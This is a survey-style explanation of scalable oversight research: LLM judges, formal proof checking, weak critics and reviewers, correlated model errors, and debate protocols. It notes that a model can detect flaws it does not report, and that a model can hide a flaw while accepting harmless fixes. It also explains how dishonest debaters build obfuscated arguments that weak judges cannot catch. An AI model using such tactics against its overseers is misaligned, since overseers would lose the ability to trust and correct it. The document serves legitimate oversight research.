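A judge can also look up what it doesn't know. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied judges that compare answers to factual questions with a list of accepted answers. Such judges tend to reject correct answers that are missing from the list. The paper's method, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches the list and otherwise consults a note based on Wikipedia passages. A model writes the searches from the question alone, so the answer can't influence which evidence the judge sees.

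FactForm judged 998 new answers, and people checked 400 of them against the facts. Its errors on correct and wrong answers averaged 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other methods. The improvement came from rejecting fewer correct answers, and FactForm accepted more wrong answers than the strictest of the other judges. Looking up facts works only when somebody has already written them down, which excludes most of what an overseer would want to know about new research.

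If judging a question is about as hard as answering it, a weak judge saves surprisingly little work. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider someone who wants to know how often a new model is right. Correct labels from experts are expensive and a judge model's verdicts are cheap but biased, so one can use many verdicts and correct them with a few labels:

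estimate = average verdict on many answers + average of (true score − verdict) on a few labelled answers

The second term corrects the average verdict, even if it is badly off. Adding verdicts to the labels reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the true scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better if the labelled answers are a random sample and the method uses only the scores. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, so the judge can then save at most half of the labels, however many verdicts it gives.

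The saving can be much smaller than half, even when the judge is right 90% of the time. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge rejects 100 answers, but only half of those are wrong, and it accepts the other 50 wrong answers. Then ρ² is about 0.2, so a measurement that would have taken 1,000 labels still takes about 800.

Without correction, a weak judge can even rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge grades answers to yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80% of which are right. A perfect model disagrees with the judge on the other 20%, so it scores 80%. A model that is right on only 90% of the questions, including all those the judge gets right, shares half of the judge's mistakes and scores 90%. Dorner and colleagues produced a similar reversal by having GPT-4 judge Claude Sonnet and a series of hypothetical models made by correcting some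 of Claude's answers.

In their experiments, judges saved less than half of the labels in nearly every case. The exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. But in the main experiment, on multiple-choice questions, the judges marked each answer by comparing it with their own, so judging couldn't be easier than answering. In a second experiment, GPT-4 compared chatbot answers, and the saving was again less than half.

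The limit no longer holds if judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four. The result therefore shows what an overseer loses if checking is no easier than doing, but not whether checking is easier.

More recent methods still need either correct labels or a bias of a known kind. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below some limit, and uses a small labelled set to estimate how often the judge is wrong in each direction. For example, if a judge flags 80% of real failures and 10% of good answers, and the true failure rate is 5%, it will flag 0.10 + (0.80 − 0.10) × 0.05 = 13.5% of all answers. The overseer can accept that many flags only because it has used the labels to estimate the judge's error rates.

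*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines judges that compare pairs of answers and may favour one position. With a Llama judge and a limited number of comparisons, allowing for bias increased the share of the best items that it found from 50% to 61%. Doing this and also choosing the comparisons that mattered most for the top of the ranking increased the share to 82%. A preference for the second position is easy to detect without labels, by swapping the two answers and seeing whether the verdict changes. A judge that consistently overvalues a certain kind of wrong answer is harder to correct, because its verdicts look the same as an accurate judge's.

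### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Checking is most clearly easier than finding when the answer is a formal proof. A program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, regardless of how honest or persuasive its author is. A weak overseer can therefore use such a program to check a proof from any model, however capable.

People who read ordinary proofs have a much harder time. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, by the computer scientists Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), Fortnow says he assumes that a new proof is wrong until convinced otherwise. As a student, he spent many hours checking every step of an important proof, but then couldn't explain the idea behind it. He gave up on fully understanding several other famous results, and trusts that their authors, and others who have presumably read them, got them right.

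In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how hard it is to find something that is easy to check. The problem is 3-SAT, a version of satisfiability in which each of the formula's conditions involves three variables. The hypothesis held that for some constant *c* above zero, every method needs at least about 2<sup>cn</sup> steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables. Doubling the number of variables would then square the time. The model found a method whose running time grows more slowly than this for every such *c*. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, give the main term of its running time as

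2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>

The exponent is *n* multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below *cn* however small *c* is.

OpenAI released the result with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Fortnow hadn't verified the argument himself but thought it safe to assume the hypothesis was false. Other researchers soon posted simpler proofs. Three leading experts, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to study the original proof with OpenAI. Their work should help people understand why the hypothesis is false.

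The difference between formal and ordinary proofs matters more as models produce more of them. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) report in *Open No More* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in a single night, covering 372 major open problems. Some came with Lean proofs, which a computer could check immediately, but the others had to wait for experts to read them. In 2022, Fortnow thought it would be a long time before AI could fill in the details of an informal proof and verify it. He says in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) that he hadn't imagined AI would also be finding the proofs within five years.

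### What the formal statement means

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to check that this is the statement people care about. A wrong definition could make a theorem trivial, and a proof could rely on an unnoticed extra assumption. For the hypothesis about 3-SAT, one has to read how the statement defines a formula, an algorithm and a step of computation. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, without judging the proof itself, and concluded that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound.

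Szeider also worked out that the better of the paper's two versions of the algorithm just tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Someone who read only that 3-SAT had become easier might expect faster software, and Lean couldn't have corrected that impression. The theorem is true, but it describes what happens as formulas grow without limit.

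How much people have to check depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. Mathematics suits the method well because a theorem that takes hundreds of pages to prove may take only a few lines to state, using definitions that mathematicians have already checked for other purposes. Payment software is harder to specify, since the specification has to cover refunds, rounding, currencies and interrupted payments, and most of those definitions are specific to the bank. Even for the much smaller programs in the Lean benchmark, about half of the specifications were arguably wrong.

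An engineer who can't read 200,000 lines of code might still be able to read a 2,000-line specification, but they would have to notice missing requirements as well as wrong ones.

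## Does a weaker critic or reviewer improve a stronger model's answers?

A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with an output or how to revise it. An engineer who overlooks a missing requirement may still recognise the problem once somebody points it out. Researchers first trained models to write critiques for human judges. They have since tried having a weak model critique a stronger model's answer, which the stronger model then revises.

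### Critics that help people

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to summarise one aspect of a short text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a model described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story takes place in a video game. People who saw the critiques found 50% more flaws, the result that had encouraged Leike. They also found the intended flaws 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster.

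*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looks for bugs in code. Critiques are hard to judge without knowing what is wrong with the code, so the researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe them. The programmers then ranked critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned from their rankings. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program.

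McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person checked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave answers the first had called flawless a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because people apparently checked only answers in which it had reported a problem.

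CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false reports. But finding more bugs doesn't guarantee better verdicts, and Leike's 2024 experiment with a bug-finding critic didn't settle whether it improves them.

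CriticGPT started from the same pretrained model as the ChatGPT models it criticised in the study, so it was roughly as capable as they were. The weak overseer was the person reading the critique.

### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't report

A critic can help only with flaws that it describes. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models detected flaws that they didn't describe. They had each model write two summaries, then chose between them in two ways. One was to take the summary that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. The other was to have the model criticise both summaries, ask people how serious the criticisms were, and take the summary with the less serious criticism.

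Choosing summaries by the model's own ratings gave better summaries than choosing by its critiques, even after people had thrown out invalid critiques. The difference was about the same for small and large models, so larger models could evidently still detect flaws that their critiques left out. Ratings also worked better on satisfiability problems, but critiques worked better on addition and reading comprehension. Some of the difference on summaries may arise because a model can learn that a certain writing style often goes with poor summaries, and so give a summary a low rating without detecting a particular flaw in it.

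The bank's engineer could ask the critic for a rating as well as a critique. If the critic rates a change to the payment software as probably faulty but names no fault, the engineer still knows to check that change more closely. A critic can also find something to criticize in nearly any output, and Saunders and colleagues warn that people may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good output from a good critique of a poor one.

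### A weak model that only gives a direction

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) have a strong model write an answer, a weak model criticise it, and the strong model revise it after reading the critique. The critique only has to point the strong model in a useful direction, for example by noting that a condition is missing or that a boundary case needs checking. This makes the weak model's job much easier, because it doesn't have to solve the problem, choose the correct answer or list every error.

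| Test | Strong model | Weak critic | Strong model alone | After the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | Phi-4, 14 billion | Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 71.7% | 75.0% |

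The weak Qwen3 model solved only 40.0% of the AIME problems itself. But the improvement on AIME from 71.7% to 75.0% is only two more correct answers out of 60, and the improvement on GPQA Diamond is about three out of 198. Only the gain on IFEval is large.

The strong model also gets a second attempt in this procedure, which might help even if the critique were worthless. Jin and colleagues repeated the procedure up to 16 times per question and counted a question as solved if any final answer was correct. Their main comparison gives the strong model the same number of final answers without critiques, which takes only half as many calls to it. Their figures also allow a comparison with equal calls, since eight revised answers and 16 unrevised ones both take 16 calls to the strong model. The revised answers solved more questions on IFEval (88.1% against 77.8%) and GPQA Diamond (86.4% against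 83.8%), but fewer on AIME (85.0% against 86.7%). With four revised answers against eight unrevised ones, only IFEval still showed an advantage. Comparing equal calls puts the revised answers at a disadvantage, because the unrevised set has twice as many chances to include a lucky correct answer.

Jin and colleagues didn't have the strong model revise its answers without a critique, which would have been a more direct control. They did test bad critiques, by looking for a critique of each question's answers that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and reusing it for all the answers to that question. On IFEval, with 16 attempts, the strong model solved 77.8% alone, 88.0% with the bad critiques and 90.8% with ordinary ones. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on having a good critique, and may have come from rereading the instructions. On GPQA Diamond, the strong model solved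 83.8% alone, 83.3% with the bad critiques and 90.4% with ordinary ones. The content of the critique seems to have mattered more there, although some of the difference comes from choosing the bad critiques by their known results.

Two other studies do compare critiques with revision alone. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) trained critics on whether their critiques led to better revisions. Answers improved more with these critiques than with revision alone, including when the revising model had 70 billion parameters. For that model, critiques from critics trained by another method were worse than none. Saunders and colleagues found that critiques beat revision alone only if the model wrote several critiques and kept the most helpful one. Writing several revisions without critiques and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well for similar computing power.

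### Training on critiques that worked

Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to answer as if it had received a critique. In each round, the strong model wrote eight answers to a question, the weak model criticised each, and the strong model revised them. The researchers kept a critique if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a check for relevance and usefulness.

The strong model then acts as its own teacher. With the critique in its prompt, it gives a probability for every possible next word at each point in its original answer. The same model without the critique learns to match these probabilities:

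loss = average over answers of Σ KL(model without critique ‖ model with critique)

The sum covers every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. For example, a model that has just read a comment about refunds is more likely to write code that checks for them. Training makes the model more likely to write that code even when nobody has mentioned refunds. The updated model then makes new mistakes, which the weak model criticises in the next round.

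On IFEval, this raised the average score from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, the score of a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds but fell back to 39.3% by the tenth. The 42.7% is probably too high, since it is the best of ten results on the same questions.

The filter is a serious problem for using this method as oversight, because it keeps a critique only if somebody already knows that the revised answer is correct. A weak overseer needs help because nobody knows this. An overseer who could check answers could also reward the strong model for correct ones without using a critic. Jin and colleagues compare the trained model only with the same model before training, so it isn't clear how much the critiques added beyond what training with the correct answers alone could have achieved.

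Programmers inserted bugs into code to train CriticGPT, which partly avoids this problem. Someone who adds a bug to a working program knows what a good critique should mention, even if they couldn't have written the program themselves. But a critic trained on inserted bugs may not find the mistakes a strong model makes on its own.

### Reviewers that write the final answer

When a weaker model only critiques, the strong model still writes the final answer. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) instead had the reviewer read another model's full answer and write the final one, keeping the original if it seemed correct. They formed 48 pairs from 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and had each model in a pair review the other, for 96 directions of review. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning.

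Such studies usually report how much review improves on the model that wrote the first answer, here called the writer. By that measure, Qwen3-8B did very well when it reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics, raising its accuracy by 33.2 points. But Qwen3-8B was 39.6 points more accurate than Llama to begin with. When the stronger model reviews,

gain over the writer = accuracy gap between the models + gain over the stronger model

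which here gives 33.2 = 39.6 − 6.4. The bank would have got 6.4 points more by asking Qwen3-8B alone and never calling Llama. Zhang and Shrestha call it capability transfer when a reviewer supplies answers that it could have given by itself. They count review as verification only if the result is more accurate than either model alone.

By this standard, review succeeded in 9 of the 96 directions. About two would pass by chance even if review made no difference. When the weaker model reviewed the stronger, the case that matters for weak overseers, review improved the stronger model's accuracy in 8 of 48 directions, made no clear difference in 18 and lowered it in 22. Seven of the eight successes were in pairs whose accuracies differed by at most 7 points. When the difference was 14 points or more, review lowered accuracy in 10 of 13 cases. In the worst case, review by Llama-3.2-3B lowered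 Qwen3-8B's accuracy on programming by 12 points.

Zhang and Shrestha also split the gain over the writer according to which model could answer each question alone. The table gives the averages in percentage points:

| Source of the change | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only the reviewer had, which review keeps | +8.4 | +1.4 |
| Right answers only the writer had, which review loses | −1.8 | −2.5 |
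| Net change where both were right or both wrong | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Gain over the writer (rounded) | +7.6 | −1.6 |

The gain from a stronger reviewer is almost entirely transfer. A correction counts as transfer if the reviewer could also have solved the problem alone, even if it found the error by carefully reading the writer's solution. Zhang and Shrestha acknowledge that this way of counting may miss some real checking.

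### Anchoring on the answer shown

Reviewers often did worse than they would have alone because they followed the answer they were reviewing. One problem was to count the natural numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so there are 11. Llama-3.1-8B listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B got 11 by itself. When it reviewed Llama's solution, it correctly wrote that the primes go up to 31, but then copied Llama's list and also answered 10.

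On questions that the reviewer answered correctly alone but the writer didn't, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the stronger model reviewed and 17% when the weaker one did. Most of the wrong final answers were the same as the writer's. Reviewers who saw their own earlier answer instead of the writer's kept more than 90% of these right answers, so reviewing isn't harmful in itself. Asking the reviewer to commit to an answer before considering the writer's solution didn't help when the request and the solution were in the same prompt.

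Reasoning at length before answering only partly helped in two small mathematics tests. It largely stopped Qwen3-8B from copying a weaker writer, but the model still often followed the stronger Qwen3-32B. The second result is the relevant one for weak overseers, because they review models stronger than themselves. The tests didn't include frontier models, so the size of the effect may differ for them.

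Weak reviewers did best when they left good answers alone. Among writer-reviewer pairs close in accuracy, the weak reviewers that helped used their own correct answers no more often than those that did harm. But they kept 92% of the correct answers that only the writer had, compared with 72% for the harmful reviewers.

### Choosing between two independent answers

On average, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on 7.5% of the questions. An ideal judge choosing between their separate answers could have answered all of these questions correctly. Review lost most of this potential gain because the final answer moved towards the writer's.

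Zhang and Shrestha therefore had both models answer alone and used a small program to choose between the answers, based on figures such as each answer's length and the probabilities the models gave to their own words. This method takes two model calls, as review does, but it used less computing power in every pair because neither model had to read the other's answer. It was 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone, 4.2 points more accurate than review by the stronger model and 2.7 points more accurate than review by the weaker one.

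The program learned from questions with known answers, however. A method that didn't need them, taking whichever answer was given the higher probability by the model that wrote it, scored 3.7 points lower than always using the stronger model. On the mathematics and knowledge questions that exactly one model got right, the stronger model was right 73.2% of the time, so a judge has to choose correctly more often than that to improve on always using the stronger model. The program chose correctly 79.4% of the time. When the weaker model saw both answers and chose between them itself, it was right only 58% to 62% of the time, depending on the order of the answers, because it often went back to its own wrong answer.

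If an engineer independently writes a small function and it gives a different result from the model's version, the engineer should run a further test before replacing the model's version, since the model is more likely to be right.

### Why the two studies disagree

Jin and colleagues found that weak models help stronger ones, while Zhang and Shrestha found that they usually don't. Much of the difference probably comes from who writes the final answer. A weak reviewer that rewrites a solution can ruin a correct one by failing to reproduce it, whereas a strong model can ignore a poor critique. The strong model also rereads its own answer instead of someone else's, so anchoring does less harm.

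The weak model also needs to know less as a critic than as a reviewer. To correct an answer, a reviewer must know the right one or be able to work it out, but a critic can point out that a solution omits a condition without knowing the correct solution. The engineer might ask what happens if a customer's card expires between a payment and its refund, and leave the model to work out the code.

The critique study lacked a control like Zhang and Shrestha's, in which models reviewed their own answers to mathematics and knowledge questions and their accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that a second attempt alone wouldn't explain a large gain on such questions, though following formatting instructions may be different. Neither study tested the same pair of models in both roles, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement between the studies comes from their different models and tests.

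The method can also improve an answer without leaving the overseer better informed. After the model has dealt with the expired card, the engineer still doesn't know whether the software is correct. The method relies on the strong model to use its knowledge when prompted, so it suits an honest model that overlooked something. A model hiding a flaw could accept every harmless suggestion and leave the flaw in place.

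### When the critic makes the same mistake

A critic can't point out a mistake that it also makes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. In its basic form, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, the similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this by also counting whether wrong answers were the same and how confident the models were.

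Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlapped more among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human figure comes from earlier research on other questions, but the difference is large.

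A weaker critic from another family might therefore be more useful than a near copy of the strong model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested something close to this. A second model reads the first model's answer, and they calculate how surprising it finds the words:

surprise = e<sup>−(average log probability of the words)</sup>

The surprise is 2 if the second model gives every word a probability of one half, and 100 if it gives every word a probability of one in a hundred. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this measure identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did. Second models of similar size from different families did as well as much stronger ones. On TriviaQA, where models have to supply the fact themselves, stronger second models did clearly better, perhaps because a model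 of similar size doesn't know the same facts.

The MMLU result is less encouraging for weak overseers than it sounds, because Gorbett and Jana never tested a verifier weaker than the model that wrote the answers. In the most successful pair of similarly sized models, the verifier was 15 points more accurate than the model it checked.

Choosing a critic from another family also doesn't remove most shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim. If they do so separately with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

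P(both accept) = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of faulty changes and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of the faulty changes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, five times as many. They could both accept at most 5%, in which case the first model would catch nothing that the second one missed.

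Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The correlation accounts for only about half of these joint errors, and the rest depends on how often each model is wrong. So a less accurate critic may share more mistakes with the strong model, even if their errors are less correlated.

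They also describe a way to find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Each model judges a claim and its opposite separately, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the overseer can be sure of 6 shared errors without checking any facts. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so their answers don't prove a shared error.

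The engineer could ask two models whether a change can charge a customer twice, then ask them separately whether it can't. If both models say yes to both questions, the engineer knows not to rely on their agreement. But two models that have learned the same wrong rounding rule could answer every such pair consistently.

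## Does a debate between strong models help a weak judge?

When two models approve the payment software, they may be making the same mistake. Debate gives one of them an incentive to disagree. Two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, and whichever convinces the judge wins. Debate combines comparison, decomposition and verification, because the judge compares two cases instead of grading one, the debaters choose which part of the question to examine, and the judge has to check only that part.

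*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work in code review. In the bank's case, one model writes a change to the software, and a second claims that the change refunds the wrong amount for a particular payment. The first model goes through the refund code line by line and arrives at the right amount. The second disputes a single line, which relies on a library (code written by somebody else) to round the amount. The first quotes the library's documentation, and the second replies that the bank's servers run an older version that rounds differently. The engineer settles the dispute by looking up the version number and doesn't have to read the rest of the change.

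If the version is correct, the engineer knows only that this objection failed. As with any critic, a failed objection is little evidence about the rest of the change unless the second model is good at finding faults.

### One path through all the arguments

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models on such debates. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they say that only experiments can show where this holds. In one of their examples, the debaters are asked where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A complete answer would also cover the beaches, the weather and every other destination. But if Alice is a strong debater, the passport was presumably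 her best objection, so the judge can prefer Bali once Bob has rebutted it.

They also prove a result about how much a judge could decide in this way. A judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can decide the questions in NP if one model supplies a certificate. With two turns, Alice's statement *x* has to survive every reply *y* that Bob could make:

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, the judge accepts (*x*, *y*)

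Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, and both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can decide every question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include all of NP, and most computer scientists believe they also include much harder questions.

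For example, the judge can catch a wrong count of primes with some addition and one easy check, without counting the primes. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. She also has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half, and the judge checks that these two counts add up to her total. Since her total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits only a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

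Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real judges make mistakes and no model plays perfectly. Bob also has to know which half is wrong. In this example he could count the primes himself, but for many other questions he would have no similar way to find out.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano fixed several problems by changing the rules. For example, dishonest debaters would make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited them. The new rules for models let an opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the time of the statement, which has no access to the rest of the debate.

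Barnes and Christiano couldn't fix what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that both debaters know contain a mistake, although neither knows where. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is easy to prove composite but very hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know reliably which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. But they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and those looked much like honest arguments.

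To build an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and supports their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has relied on several false claims without knowing which ones are false.

Suppose the finished argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 20 at random will find the error only 2% of the time. The honest debater can say that there is a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough to search or still holds if a few steps are wrong. They think many important decisions have no such argument, because experts often know things from experience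 that they can't break into steps a layperson could check.

### Asking one side for probabilities

A later protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. An honest debater can then win with a reasonable amount of computation. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even if the model's own reasoning was short. For the payment software, the debater would have to document in detail why every piece of code works.

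Prover-estimator debate keeps the splitting but changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims about the software, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a probability of 90%. This is correct as far as anyone can tell, so Alice can't reliably show that he is wrong, and she loses. Bob no longer has to find the flaw to win. If all ten claims are true and Alice knows why, she can win by picking any of them and arguing that 90% is too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can defend himself on average with computation comparable to Alice's.

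The drawback is that Alice can lose with a correct argument. If an argument depends on 1,000 independent claims all being true, it is 90% likely to hold when each claim has a probability of 99.99%, but only 37% likely when each has a probability of 99.9%. Human judges aren't precise enough to tell 99.99% from 99.9%. The protocol therefore works for an honest prover only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its claims change slightly. For software, this could be a large set of overlapping tests, none of which is decisive by itself.

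Safety doesn't depend on stability, because Bob can still beat an incorrect argument without it. The protocol returns no answer to questions for which stability fails (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*), so it is of little use if this happens often. According to a summary of that work, debate also needs good human input and some guarantee that training explores enough of what the model could do.

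Three researchers found an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the proof and corrected it for the July 2026 version. Barnes praised the technical work in a comment under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), but didn't think it should change people's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

The theorem also doesn't show whether models will learn to play well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long texts. The estimator's probabilities didn't reliably improve, and the prover hardly changed during training. It often split claims into pieces that had little to do with them. Guan and Hou attribute these failures to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can achieve. They say the models' small size isn't the whole explanation, but their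 experiments can't really show this because the largest model had only 8 billion parameters. The experiments also didn't include deliberately obfuscated arguments, so they didn't test the protocol's main purpose.

### Consultancy, a low bar

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. In the standard version, researchers assign the model the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Consultancy stands in for a bad case of ordinary human feedback, where people can't tell whether a persuasive model is right.

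A judge who always believes such a consultant is right half the time. Suppose a judge gets 70% of the questions right alone, 50% after consultancy and 60% after a debate. Debate beats consultancy by 10 points, but the judge would have done better to ignore the debaters. To show that debate helps, an experiment also has to compare it with the judge answering alone.

### When only the debaters can read the text

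In the first experiment on debate, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When two competing agents chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed.

Later experiments hid a story from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens, each question with one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for three rounds. The judge, either a language model or a person hired for the study, couldn't read the story, but a program checked whether each quotation was genuine.

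| Judge | Alone | After consultancy | After debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

The last figure for people comes from an earlier study on a wider set of questions. The judges gained 28 points from debate in both rows. People did no better when they could question the debaters between rounds. When people chose the wrong answer, it was most often because the honest debater had argued poorly, usually by picking bad quotations.

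Earlier studies had found that one- and two-turn debates between people didn't help judges with questions from the same collection, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debates between people did help. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the 2023 researchers attributed the difference to the fact that their debates went on until the judge had heard enough, the judge could ask questions, and the judge couldn't read any of the story.

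The genuine quotations are essential because, as Khan and colleagues note, a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different story. The setup therefore shows that debate can reveal hidden evidence. It tests less directly whether debate would help the bank's engineer, who can open every file but can't understand them all.

Kenton and colleagues extended the design in 2024 to three sets of questions about a text hidden from the judge. Every judge did better with debate than when answering directly, except the weakest, Gemma 7B, for which debate made no difference. But all the judges did best when they could read the text.

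### When the judge can see everything

On the other six sets, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so its only disadvantage was lower ability. Debate still beat consultancy, but its advantage over direct answering mostly disappeared. On the questions without images, GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse, though it was judging copies of itself and so wasn't a weak overseer. On questions with images, debate made no clear difference. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

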